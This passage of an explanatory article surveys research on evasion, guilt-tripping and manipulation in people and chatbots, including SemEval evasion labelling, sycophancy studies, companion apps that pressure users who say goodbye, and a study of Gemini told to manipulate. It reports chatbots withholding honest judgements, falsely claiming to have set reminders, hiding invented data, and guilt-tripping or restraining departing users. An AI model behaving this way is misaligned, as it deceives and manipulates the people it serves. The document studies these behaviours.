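| | Claiming ignorance | Says they don't know | "We haven't seen the figures yet" |
| | Clarification | Asks what the question means | "Do you mean the federal tax?" |

This scheme separates refusal, uncertainty and clarifying questions from evasion, as Nadia would want to. But its "ambivalent" group is broader than evasion because it includes implicit answers, which can tell the listener everything they asked for.

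Similar schemes exist outside American politics. *PolERo* (2026) provides 3,574 labelled examples from Romanian political speech. *EvasionBench* (2026) classifies executives' answers to questions about company results as direct, intermediate or fully evasive. One executive who was asked about the balance sheet and possible mergers discussed only the balance sheet. His answer counts as intermediate whether he was hiding a merger or had nothing to report.

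#### How well people and systems separate the categories

Three annotators labelled the same 317 answers. Thomas and colleagues report their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders. It was 0.97 for telling clear replies from clear non-replies and 0.71 for telling clear replies from ambivalent ones. It was lower for some finer distinctions, such as general answers versus deflection (0.56) and general versus implicit answers (0.43). The annotators had taken daily lessons and quizzes with an expert, so carelessness is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement.

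The competing systems had the same difficulty. The best one scored 0.89 on the three levels of clarity but only 0.68 on the nine categories, and the median system scored about 0.52 on the nine. These scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones. F1 combines precision (the share of the system's labels that are right) with recall (the share of real cases it finds).

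*ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Tran Tan and Dinh Thien, 2026) reports these figures for its best system, which used the language model Grok-4-Fast. The system's precision and recall imply the following counts for a test set of 308 answers.

| Category | Real cases | Times the system used the label | Correct labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging | 54 | 12 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
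| Deflection | 21 | 50 | 11 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| General | 52 | 42 | 15 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The system found only 19% of the dodges, though 83% of the answers it labeled as dodges were correctly labeled, giving an F1 of about 0.30. It most often mislabeled dodges as implicit answers, although the annotators had found no answer in them at all. It scored 0.80 on the three levels of clarity, so it could usually identify an answer as ambivalent but not which kind of ambivalent answer it was. The team still came eighth of 33 in the nine-category contest.

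Tentative language causes errors too. Syed and Pedersen (2026) found in *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* that their system often labelled direct answers as ambivalent when they contained phrases such as "I believe". A labeller that makes this error would penalize a chatbot for honestly expressing uncertainty.

Thomas and colleagues caution against treating the labels as verdicts on a speaker's honesty or intent, but the prompt can still introduce suspicion. The prompt for AsymVerify, which tied for second place on clarity, told the model that politicians are skilled at appearing to answer while evading, and that it should be skeptical. This may help when labelling presidents' answers, but researchers who reused such a prompt on chatbots would be telling the model to expect evasion.

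### What chatbots do when a direct answer is awkward

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared what seven models said about a person with what they said to that person. It used 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts and 400 about unpopular opinions. The models received each post both as somebody else's post to comment on and as a message from the user. When a model had judged the writer of a conflict post to be in the wrong, it withheld that judgement from the user in 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of cases.

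With opinions, the models often took no position. The researchers read these replies and found four recurring patterns:

- **Selective engagement:** The model responds only to the least contested part of a post. When a user accused a political group of hypocrisy and mentioned hostile comments online, models replied that online discussions can become heated.
- **Rephrasing:** The model restates the opinion and adds that the issue is complex.
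- **Display of concern:** The model comforts the user and leaves the opinion alone.
- **Topic-shifting questions:** The model asks an open question that leads away from the claim. The researchers noticed this in GPT-5.

These patterns come from reading a sample, so they don't show how common each one is. The comparison is also flawed because the prompt about somebody else's post asked for a comment, while the version presented as the user's own contained only the post. If a user states an opinion without asking anything, a model that takes no position hasn't left a question unanswered. Adding "What do you think?" to the user's version would show how much of the gap comes from the missing request.

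Another part of the study avoids this problem because it changed only what the model was told about the user's mood. When the system prompt described the user as angry, GPT-4o became 63 percentage points more likely to replace a disagreement with no position. That figure rests on about 38 posts, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 also shifted to neutrality more often when the user was in a bad mood, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed little. Li and colleagues started from a theory of ingratiation, which holds that people flatter or agree in order to please, and they note that it doesn't cleanly predict this shift. Equivocation theory does predict it, because criticizing an upset person may hurt them, agreeing would contradict the model's other assessment, and a vague reply avoids both. Bavelas's group used almost the same dilemma in earlier experiments, in which people had to choose between lying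 and hurting a friend's feelings.

#### Requests beyond a model's abilities

In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of awkward request. They found 450 conversations in which users seemed to expect something the chatbot could not do, such as opening a web page, running code or drawing a picture. The chatbot, which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 without any tools, gave five kinds of reply.

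| Kind of reply | Example | Does the user learn about the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Asked to recall an earlier message, it explained that it keeps nothing between sessions | Yes |
| Answering with qualifications | It wrote a program to extract data from a web page it had not seen, and warned that the page's structure might differ | Partly |
| Steering to another task | Asked for 56⁷⁹ × 9206, it supplied a Python script | Perhaps, on noticing that the number is missing |
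| Fabricating compliance | Asked for a reminder in two days, it said it had set one | No |
| Attempting the task without mentioning limits | It worked out the Earth's temperature as 0.6 kelvin, when the usual answer is about 255 | No |

Only steering looks much like diversion, and it is a mild case because the user could run the script and get the number. Fabrication is worse for the user, but it isn't evasion because it gives a direct but false answer.

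The researchers counted only the refusals, which an automatic search for phrases such as "I cannot" found in 30.7% of the conversations. The rate was 62.9% for requests for pictures and other non-text output but 25.3% for requests that needed the internet, possibly because a chatbot limited to text can easily invent the contents of a web page but can't fake a picture. Current assistants can often browse and run code, so these percentages are a poor guide to how they behave, but the five kinds of reply remain useful for describing how a model responds to requests that test the limits of its abilities.

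#### Answers that look thorough

A long answer can also be evasive. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for testing how well models judge conversations. Each item pairs a good conversation with one that contains a single planted flaw. In an evasive reply, the assistant gives details related to the main point but leaves out the figures or terms the user needs. Asked how much a company's debt grew, for instance, it might describe the lenders, interest rates and repayment schedule without saying how much the debt grew. The benchmark treats unnecessary refusal, failure to ask for clarification and fabrication as separate flaws.

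The researchers instructed a model to produce each flaw, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often chatbots evade or why. It does show how judges can misapply the label. The strongest judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used every label about as often as it should have. Weaker judges overused "evasion", in the worst case by 41.6 percentage points, and missed many refusals and failures to clarify. If evasion made up about a seventh of the flaws, as in the original sampling, the worst judge applied the label to more than half of all the flaws. A weak judge can therefore make chatbots look evasive when they have openly refused. An unclear definition can also make a fair answer look evasive, as probably happened with CogManip's obfuscation score.

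### "Let's focus on fixing this"

Suppose Omar's website goes down and he asks his coding assistant, "Did you cause this error?" The assistant replies, "Let's focus on fixing this." The SemEval scheme classifies this reply as dodging. There are at least four possible explanations for why the assistant gave it.

| Explanation | How it would produce the reply | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A learned habit of helpfulness | During training, raters preferred replies that got on with the repair | Ask about an error that a colleague caused, and ask again once the site is working |
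| A rule against admitting fault | The company's system prompt forbids accepting blame | Read the system prompt, then rerun the conversation without the rule |
| No record of the earlier action | The assistant changed the site in another session, or the change is no longer in the text it can see | Look at what text the model received, then paste in the log and ask again |
| Concealment | The model has the record and avoids the question because the answer is damaging | With the record present and no such rule, compare its own errors with other people's, and cases where Omar can check with cases where he can't |

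The missing record is a plausible explanation, as real conversations show, and the easiest to test. In the study by O'Brien and colleagues, one user told a chatbot that a laptop had died during an earlier conversation about physics. The chatbot offered to continue that conversation, although it had no access to it. Omar can test the explanation by pasting in the log. If the assistant then says, "Yes, my change to the configuration file broke it", the missing record probably accounts for its earlier answer.

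If the assistant still dodges, Omar could ask about an error his colleague made. If the assistant just tends to move on to the repair, it would give the same reply whoever was at fault. The dodging should also fade once the site is working, because there is nothing left to fix. If a rule causes the dodging, removing the rule should change the reply. The people with a motive to avoid blame would then be those at the company that wrote the rule, much as an insurer may tell drivers never to admit fault after a crash.

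Showing that the assistant is concealing something takes more evidence. One sign would be that it answers plainly about other people's errors but dodges questions about its own, though training could also produce this difference if raters marked down replies that admitted mistakes. A habit learned that way should be about equally strong whether or not Omar can discover the truth, whereas an assistant that was hiding something should dodge more when it has reason to think Omar can't see the log. Because a model's replies vary by chance, Omar would need to rerun the same conversation many times to detect such a difference.

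In another conversation from the same study, the chatbot wrote code for a weather dataset it could not open and guessed some column names. When the code failed, it told the user to make sure that those columns existed, without mentioning that it had made them up. Its guess was still in the conversation, so a missing record cannot explain the reply. To test whether the model was unable to spot the error, researchers could show it the same code as a stranger's work and ask what went wrong. If it immediately suspected invented column names, inability would not explain the reply either.

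Asking the assistant why it changed the subject would help much less, because a model can give a reason that did not produce its reply. For example, one chatbot in the study refused to extract data from a website, saying this was unethical, when it also had no internet access.

### The better vocabulary for chatbots

Equivocation research describes chatbot deflection better than Simon's list does. Anyone can check whether the assistant dodged Omar's question by reading two lines of text, but calling the dodge "diversion" in Simon's sense also claims that the assistant was trying to escape the subject, which three of the four explanations don't require. The neutral terms also suit labellers better, provided the categories are broad, because both people and models have trouble with finer ones.

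Bavelas's explanation is less certain to apply to chatbots than her way of describing answers. A politician who offends half the voters may lose an election, but a chatbot faces no obvious equivalent. Training could play a similar role if it penalized both harsh and false replies, so that vague ones were safest. The experiments with users' moods fit this idea, but nobody has shown that such penalties caused the vague replies. Developers could test it by training two copies of a model, one with raters who mark down tactful disagreement and one with raters who reward it, and comparing how often each copy takes no position.

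The clinical term becomes more reasonable when separate evidence shows a purpose, as it did for Gore. A system prompt that tells a shop's chatbot to change the subject whenever customers mention a safety defect would be such evidence. If a companion app ignores a user's goodbye, the company's business interest in longer chats might be too. The purpose would then belong to the company, which can also decide whether giving a straight answer has bad consequences for its chatbot.

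## Guilt-tripping, shaming and playing the victim

Suppose Leo has admitted that he hit a post, and Nadia asks him to pay for the car door. Denial and evasion won't help him much now, but he can still make her feel bad for asking. Guilt-tripping, shaming and playing the victim each target a different feeling, and each has a legitimate counterpart.

| Tactic | Feeling it works on | Leo's tactic | Legitimate counterpart |
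|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt-tripping | Nadia's guilt about something she did | "I drove you to work for a month, and you send me a bill?" | A fair reproach: "You knew the brakes were bad and didn't tell me" |
| Shaming | Nadia's shame about the person she is | "What sort of sister counts every penny?" | Honest criticism: "You shouted at me in front of my kids" |
| Playing the victim | Nadia's pity for Leo | "I haven't slept for days over this", when he has | A truthful report of being hurt: the same words, when he hasn't |

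Emotion Researcher's *The Functions of Guilt* says that people feel guilt when they judge a specific behaviour of theirs and shame when they judge themselves as a person. Nadia can apologize for shouting, but she has no obvious way to make up for being a petty sister. A reproach about something she did is also easier to check than one about her character. If she knew about the brakes and said nothing, Leo's reproach is fair, even if it makes her feel guilty and he is glad about that.

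Playing the victim is harder to identify because the honest and dishonest versions can be word for word the same. Knowing how Leo slept may not settle it either. If he really is sleeping badly but mentions it only to avoid paying, he still fits Simon's definition, which doesn't require the suffering to be fake. But so does anyone who says they are hurt because they want an apology. It helps to ask whether the suffering is a reason for what the speaker wants. Leo's bad nights are a reason to postpone the conversation, but not a reason for Nadia to pay for the door. (If he also denied the damage and accused her of attacking him, he would be combining tactics in a pattern that researchers call DARVO, for "deny, attack, and reverse victim and offender".)

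### The Indirect Aggression Scales

*Measuring adult indirect aggression* (Forrest, Eatough and Shevlin, 2005) introduced the Indirect Aggression Scales, a questionnaire that connects these tactics to research on aggression. Adults report how often they have hurt others in roundabout ways or been treated that way themselves. In her doctoral thesis, *Individual differences in the social expression of aggression*, Forrest describes how she developed the questions.

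She began by interviewing 12 adults about aggression in their own lives. She counted an action as aggressive if its "apparent intent" was to cause physical or psychological harm. She sorted the indirect examples into five types: social exclusion, gossip, undermining someone's self-esteem, malicious humour and guilt induction.

Three of the interviews show how much the evidence for guilt induction can vary. Peter's father disliked his horror comics and told him to think of his mother, but when Peter asked her, she said she didn't mind them. Susannah admitted making a friend feel guilty for backing out of a trip. Ian said that his PhD supervisor talked about his own private life to win sympathy and pressure Ian. Peter had checked his father's claim and Susannah was describing her own aim, but Ian was guessing at his supervisor's. The supervisor may simply have been unhappy and had poor judgement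 about whom to tell.

Forrest wrote 56 items based on the interviews and selected 35. One version of the questionnaire asked people what they had done to others, and the other asked what others had done to them. Each version went to 294 students at universities in the English Midlands, who answered on a five-point scale from "never" to "regularly". Their median age was 20. Exploratory factor analysis produced three factors instead of five, and Forrest kept 25 items.

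| Factor | Sample item | Items | Cronbach's alpha, aggressor version | Cronbach's alpha, target version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social exclusion | "Purposefully left them out of activities" | 10 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Malicious humour | "Used sarcasm to insult them" | 9 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Guilt induction | "Tried to influence them by making them feel guilty" | 6 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The six guilt items have an alpha of 0.81, which implies an average correlation between items of about 0.42. That is much higher than the 0.19 for the proactive aggression items in the Quebec study, so the guilt items are well correlated with each other. They include emotional blackmail, undue pressure and using a relationship to change somebody's decision.

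The results give no support for treating shaming as a separate tactic, because the items about undermining people did not form a factor of their own. Among aggressors, "Belittled them" loaded almost equally on malicious humour (0.44) and guilt induction (0.43). Its strongest loading was on a different factor in each version of the questionnaire, so Forrest dropped it, along with an item about making someone feel inferior. Forrest kept items about sarcasm and public embarrassment under malicious humour, so the questionnaire still covers part of what Simon calls shaming.

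Only one item covers playing the victim. It describes pretending to be hurt or angry to make someone feel bad. In the aggressor version, this item loaded at 0.41 on guilt induction and 0.32 on social exclusion, so it was not a very clean measure of either.

Forrest also ran a confirmatory factor analysis, but on the same students' answers, so it couldn't show whether the three factors would reappear in other people. One fit index was 0.85, below the usual threshold of 0.90, while two newer ones were acceptable.

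A deeper problem is that the items include judgements a labeller would have to verify. The target version asks how often someone "pretended" to be hurt or applied "undue" pressure. If Nadia wrongly believes that Leo is faking, her answer still raises the score. People answering as targets averaged 2.3 per guilt item, and those answering as aggressors averaged 2.1, where 2 means "occasionally". Forrest didn't test the gap because the two groups were different people, but it could easily arise if people judge their own motives more kindly than other people's. Men and women did not differ significantly on any of the scales.

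The scales show that people who report one kind of guilt induction tend to report others, and that these acts can be distinguished from exclusion and mockery. They don't show that guilt induction is aggressive, because Forrest selected the behaviours for being aggressive. Guilt induction is "indirect" only in that the speaker disguises the attack, since a guilt trip needs no go-between. No item covers minimization, diversion or most of the other tactics on Simon's list.

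### Guilt between people who are close

Guilt is useful in close relationships, which is partly why people can exploit it. The social psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues argued in 1994 that guilt arises mainly between people who care about each other, and that it leads them to treat each other well, repair harm they cause, and sometimes give in to a less powerful partner. For example, a grandmother who can't make her grandchildren visit can make them feel guilty by telling them how quiet the house has been.

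Miceli (1992), in *How to make someone feel guilty*, likewise describes inducing guilt as an effective way of exercising power over someone. But she distinguishes aggressive strategies from "adoptive" ones, in which the speaker cares about the other person's interests. Few people would call a father manipulative for deliberately making his son feel guilty about driving drunk.

Vangelisti, Daly and Rudnick studied how people do this in conversation. In a series of four studies published in 1991, they identified 12 ways of making someone feel guilty. The most common were:

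- reminding people of their obligations to the relationship
- listing the sacrifices the speaker has made for them
- reminding them of the duties of their role, for example as a parent
- comparing them with someone else
- asking them questions

People mostly used guilt to persuade, and were more likely to use it in closer relationships. They also thought others used it more than they did, which fits the gap between aggressors' and targets' scores on Forrest's questionnaire. Leo's remark about driving Nadia to work is an example of the sacrifices on the list. But the list doesn't separate fair from unfair uses of guilt, because a wife who reminds her husband that he promised to collect the children is also citing an obligation.

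Guilt-tripping can be common without being effective. *When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) combined earlier studies of guilt appeals, which are messages that try to persuade people by making them feel guilty. It found only a small persuasive effect overall, according to Washington State University's *Guilt not as persuasive if directly tied to personal responsibility*. Appeals worked better when they drew on a general wish to improve society. Making people feel responsible for a misdeed was not effective, perhaps because they saw the appeal as manipulative.

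That may still fit the clinical picture, in which an accusation of selfishness makes someone give way. A charity that blames people for a famine has no relationship with them to threaten, whereas Leo can stop speaking to Nadia. And if guilt works only on conscientious people, as Simon claims, a small average effect could reflect a large effect on them and none on everyone else.

### Feeling like a victim and playing one

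Researchers have mostly measured victimhood as a feeling. In *The tendency for interpersonal victimhood*, Gabay, Hameiri and colleagues (2020) describe a personality trait, a lasting sense of being the victim in many kinds of relationships. They developed a questionnaire for it and examined its correlates and consequences in eight studies. The trait has four parts: a need for recognition of one's suffering, a sense of moral superiority, a lack of empathy for others, and dwelling on past injuries.

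In a typical item, respondents say how important it is to them that people who hurt them acknowledge the injustice. *Perceptions of Victimhood and Entrepreneurial Tendencies* used a nine-item version with 208 Israeli students and found a Cronbach's alpha of 0.73, which is adequate for research.

But a high score doesn't mean that someone plays the victim. A person who sincerely feels wronged by everyone would score high, as might someone whom several people really have mistreated, while a con artist who cries on cue could score low. *Exploring self-victimhood's place in moral personality and unethical organizational behavior* notes that earlier research linked the trait to antagonistic behaviour. That link, if real, fits Lancer's view that playing the victim is usually unconscious at least as well as it fits Simon's.

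### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Chatbots can produce all three kinds of remark, and a companion app has a commercial reason to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how such apps reply when a user says goodbye. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found a farewell in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two other datasets. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

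They then tested six popular apps, 200 times each:

1. GPT-4o, playing a user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot.
2. The researchers sent a goodbye chosen at random from a prepared set, such as "I think I'll log off now".
3. They recorded the chatbot's reply, then started again with a new conversation or account so that the chatbot could not draw on earlier chats.

The study therefore used the apps' real replies to fictitious users. Two authors read the replies, agreed on six categories of manipulation and coded every reply. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.91 and 0.99 for the five apps in which they found any manipulation, and they analysed only the replies on which they agreed.

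Manipulative replies made up 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's. Across these five apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) were manipulative. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and De Freitas and colleagues had expected it to differ. A companion app can therefore let people leave without manipulating them, but one example isn't enough to establish that the app's purpose made the difference, since its underlying model and instructions may differ too.

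The table gives the number of replies in each category, worked out from the published percentages. The counts add up to 401 because some replies belong to more than one category.

| Category | Replies | Example | Nearest tactic on Simon's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | 128 | "You're leaving already?" | Guilt-tripping, if anything |
| Emotional neglect | 79 | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | Playing the victim and guilt-tripping |
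| Pressure to respond | 74 | "I didn't even get an answer!" | Guilt-tripping |
| Fear of missing out | 58 | "I want to say one more thing" | None |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 50 | "No, you're not going" | Covert intimidation, though the threat is open |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 12 | Carrying on as if the user had said nothing | Selective inattention |

Of the six categories, emotional neglect most closely matches the clinical descriptions. The chatbot presents itself as suffering and holds the user responsible. This category made up about 8% of the 1,000 replies. None of the six corresponds to shaming, possibly because insulting users tends to drive them away.

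The largest category, "premature exit", is also the most doubtful, because good friends say "You're leaving already?" at the door and guests take it as a compliment. Without the replies whose only fault was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, between 246 and 273 would remain, or about a quarter of the total. That is still a lot for a conversation of four exchanges. Pita's argument implies that the coders' near-perfect agreement doesn't settle whether "premature exit" belongs in the count.

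Role-play may account for some of the replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and someone may have written some of them to be jealous or possessive. The chatbot that grabs the user's arm sounds like one of these. But Replika offers a single supportive companion, and almost a third of its replies counted as manipulative. De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether the behaviour came from training, developers' instructions or something else, so it is also unclear who, if anyone, intended it.

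### Why people stayed

De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,161 American adults to test whether such replies keep people talking. Each participant talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a chatbot running on GPT-4, and then chose one of three goodbyes to send. Jessie answered with a randomly assigned reply, either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones. Participants could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

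In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read either a short exchange with the same manipulative replies or a neutral one, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The last column shows their average ratings.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |
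| Premature exit | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting significantly longer than the neutral one. Hardly anyone stayed after a neutral goodbye, so the increases of up to 14 times reported in the paper's abstract start from a very small baseline. In the most effective condition, people sent three or four more messages and stayed about a minute and a half.

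The reply that most resembled a guilt trip kept people for the shortest time and was among the most likely to put them off the app. A hint that Jessie had one more thing to say kept people longest and did not detectably put them off the app, although people still rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that trained its chatbot only to prolong conversations would have more reason to encourage the hint than the guilt trip.

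After the chat, participants rated how angry, curious and guilty they had felt on reading Jessie's reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers used mediation analysis to test whether a message changed a feeling and whether people with more of that feeling stayed longer or wrote more. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after all five replies, but not why they stayed longer. Guilt explained none of the effects, even after Jessie said it existed solely for the user.

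That counts against a simple clinical reading, that people stayed because the reply made them feel selfish. It is weaker evidence about companion apps in daily use, because guilt depends on closeness and participants had talked to Jessie for only 15 minutes. A follow-up with 1,160 people found no difference between 5-minute and 15-minute conversations, but it tested only the hint. Nobody has run the same experiment on people who have talked to a companion every evening for a year. The researchers also didn't measure conscientiousness, so they couldn't test Simon's claim about who is vulnerable.

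Mediation analysis has its own weakness. The researchers randomly assigned the replies, but not people's feelings. People also reported those feelings only after they had finished chatting, and someone who had just spent two minutes asking Jessie questions might conclude that they had been curious.

Politeness may matter as well. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written back after a manipulative reply. When the reply used emotional neglect, 54% responded politely, 21% reacted negatively and 2% seemed curious. One person reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough". Another said they were leaving and that the chatbot would now stop existing. People may comfort a chatbot to avoid feeling rude, which is close to guilt, but the questionnaire didn't ask about politeness.

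Participants in the experiment also said goodbye when they were told to, rather than when they had decided to leave. Many apparently did want to go, since 75% of those who wrote back said again that they were leaving. Some participants later discussed the study on Reddit, where they called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive" and compared it to former friends and partners.

### Guilt in political arguments

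People can stay in a chat without changing their minds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether a chatbot could change people's beliefs and actions. Its nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, and covered public policy, investments and health supplements.

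Participants first rated their opinion from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that argued for one side, while the others discussed the subject with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns. The model had a hidden goal of persuading them, and in half of these conversations it was also instructed to use manipulative cues. Afterwards, participants rated their opinion again and had a chance to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to a campaign group, which they did not know the researchers had invented.

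Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including "appeals to guilt". The definition covers making people feel they have acted wrongly or harmed others, or would do so by failing to act. It doesn't require the accusation to be false or exaggerated, so fair criticism could count. If Gemini told someone that opposing a subsidy would leave poor farmers worse off, the label might apply whether or not the claim was true.

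At least one of the eight cues appeared in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they didn't. The three most common cues were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, and blaming or disparaging other groups.

These counts depend on a model judge that was 95% accurate on clear examples labelled by experts, but agreed with ordinary raters only 57% of the time on a more difficult set. When experts reviewed a small sample of the difficult cases, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the model, and −0.05, no better than chance, between the experts and the ordinary raters. These figures cover all eight cues, so agreement on guilt alone may have been higher or lower.

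People changed their beliefs and behavior less in conversations that contained appeals to guilt, which fits the finding that blaming people persuades them poorly. The same was true of appeals to fear, while beliefs changed more in conversations where Gemini disparaged other groups. But the researchers didn't assign guilt at random within the conversations, so Gemini may have appealed to guilt because people were already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues also didn't correct for testing many cues and outcomes, so some of the weaker associations may be due to chance.

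The researchers assigned people to the two sets of instructions at random, so comparing them avoids the problem of stubborn participants. In the policy experiments, telling the model to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies with a cue, but made no significant difference to the outcomes. Among people who already leaned the model's way or were neutral, 56% became substantially more convinced when it had those instructions and 55% when it didn't, compared with 47% of those who read the cards. In one group 175 of 1,193 people donated, and in the other 174 of 1,192 did. The instructions did shift some opinions about investments and supplements, but the researchers didn't count cues in those conversations. Even the policy result covers all eight cues together, so appeals to guilt could have put some people off while another cue won others over.

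## Using the clinical list to label conversations

Researchers who want to find manipulation in thousands of conversations need categories that people can apply without knowing the speakers. In 2024, a team at Dartmouth College adapted Simon's list to label 4,000 film dialogues, creating a dataset called *MentalManip*. Other teams have since borrowed its labels or search phrases.

Labellers first decide whether a dialogue contains mental manipulation. If it does, they choose from 11 techniques and, if they also see a victim, from five vulnerabilities. The researchers define mental manipulation as using language to influence, alter or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. This definition doesn't require concealment, which is central to covert aggression. A man who begs his wife not to leave is trying to change how she feels for his own benefit,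 so his begging fits the definition even though he hides nothing.

### From eighteen tactics to eleven labels

The five vulnerabilities are essentially the five traits that Simon thinks manipulators exploit. The techniques differ more from his list.

| Label in the dataset | What the manipulator does | Nearest tactics on Simon's list |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Denies wrongdoing or pretends to be confused | Denial, feigning ignorance or confusion |
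| Evasion | Ignores something, or answers vaguely or irrelevantly | Evasion, selective inattention, some diversion |
| Feigning innocence | Implies that any harm was accidental | Feigning innocence |
| Rationalization | Makes excuses for inappropriate behaviour | Rationalization |
| Playing the victim | Poses as a victim to win sympathy or attention, or to distract from misconduct | Playing the victim, some diversion |
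| Playing the servant | Passes off a selfish motive as service to a noble cause | Playing the servant |
| Shaming or belittlement | Uses sarcasm, criticism and put-downs | Shaming |
| Intimidation | Makes veiled threats | Covert intimidation |
| Brandishing anger | Uses anger to shock someone into submission | Brandishing anger |
| Accusation | Suggests that the other person is at fault, selfish, uncaring or has life too easy | Guilt-tripping, projecting the blame, vilifying the victim |
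| Persuasion or seduction | Uses charm, emotional appeals or logical reasoning to lower someone's defences | Seduction |

Minimization and lying have no label. When Chris tells Dana that mocking her was only a joke, a labeller would have to call the remark denial or rationalization, or leave it unlabelled. When he responds by asking why she is always on her phone, "evasion" fits because the reply is irrelevant. But "evasion" also covers vague answers that stay on the subject, so nobody can use these labels to count diversions separately.

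"Accusation" is broader than Simon's guilt-tripping, because a guilt-tripper wants the other person to give way, while an accuser only has to suggest that the other person is at fault. If a labeller mistook Dana for the manipulator, her truthful complaint about the dinner would count as an accusation. "Persuasion or seduction" is broader still, since it could include winning someone over with a sound argument. Researchers therefore can't use these labels to measure how often people use guilt-tripping or minimization in Simon's sense.

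### How the researchers chose the dialogues

Manipulation is rare in most conversation, so the Dartmouth team searched for likely examples before asking anyone to label them:

1. They started with a public collection of 220,579 exchanges from 617 film scripts.
2. They searched the web for "phrases manipulative people use" and similar terms, and condensed what they found on popular advice sites into 175 phrases. A dialogue qualified if one of its sentences contained enough of the words in a phrase, from 70% for the longest phrases to all of them for the shortest. This produced 1,406 dialogues.
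3. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to flag manipulative dialogues in the whole collection. They read 1,378 of the flagged dialogues and judged only 464 to be manipulative. They then trained a smaller model on these judgements and used it to select 3,739 of the dialogues that GPT-4 had flagged.
4. They removed duplicates and broken dialogues, which left 4,876.
5. They recruited 17 students and assigned three to each dialogue. Each student could choose up to three techniques and two vulnerabilities. After a quality review, 4,000 dialogues remained.

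The researchers searched for phrases including "you are too sensitive", "I do not remember" and "watch your step", so the selection of material depended partly on popular ideas about how manipulators talk. The students then labelled the material using Simon's list, which comes from a popular book about manipulators. Film characters who manipulate people in unfamiliar ways are less likely to be in the dataset, so it can't show whether the list covers most manipulation. It also can't show how common each technique is, because a technique's frequency in the dataset depends partly on which phrases the researchers searched for.

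The phrases account for only about 27% of the candidates, counting duplicates. The rest came from the model trained on the researchers' judgements of dialogues that GPT-4 had already flagged, so it would tend to miss whatever they and GPT-4 had overlooked. Films add another bias, since screenwriters usually want the audience to notice when a character is scheming.

The process isn't completely circular, because the students could reject a candidate. "Watch your step" can be a threat or a warning about icy stairs. The students found no manipulation in about 30% of the final dialogues. To test the list itself, researchers could ask people to describe, in their own words, any manipulation in a random sample of conversations, and then check how many of the descriptions match a tactic on the list.

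### How far the students agreed

The students agreed moderately on whether a dialogue was manipulative (Fleiss' kappa = 0.596). All three gave the same answer for 2,915 of the 4,000 dialogues, and they split two to one on the other 1,085. These counts give exactly the reported kappa, so it was calculated only from the dialogues that passed the quality review. If the 876 dialogues that the researchers dropped were harder to judge, agreement on the full set was lower.

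The Dartmouth team gives no chance-corrected figure for agreement on the techniques. In 802 dialogues, exactly two of the three students saw manipulation, so only those two chose techniques. They had at least one technique in common in 406 of these dialogues, or about half. If each had picked two of the 11 techniques at random, they would have had at least one in common 35% of the time. If each had picked three, it would have been 66%. Without knowing how many techniques the students usually picked, we can't tell whether they agreed more often than they would have by chance.

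Some students said that long sessions made them start to see manipulation everywhere. Others recognised dialogue from films such as *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. The researchers mention this as a possible influence on the labels, but it may have made some labels more accurate. A student who has seen the film knows who is lying and what each character wants. The definitions require this knowledge, and a few lines of dialogue often don't provide it. Showing half the labellers the whole film would show how much this knowledge changes the labels.

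### Reality television, courtrooms and web videos

Three later datasets replaced the film scripts with other kinds of conversation.

| Dataset | Material | Labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MentalManip* (2024) | 4,000 film dialogues | Yes or no, plus 11 techniques based on Simon's | κ = 0.596 for yes or no |
| MultiManip (2025) | 220 conversations from a reality show | The same 11 techniques, plus "non-manipulative" | κ = 0.429 for all 12 labels together |
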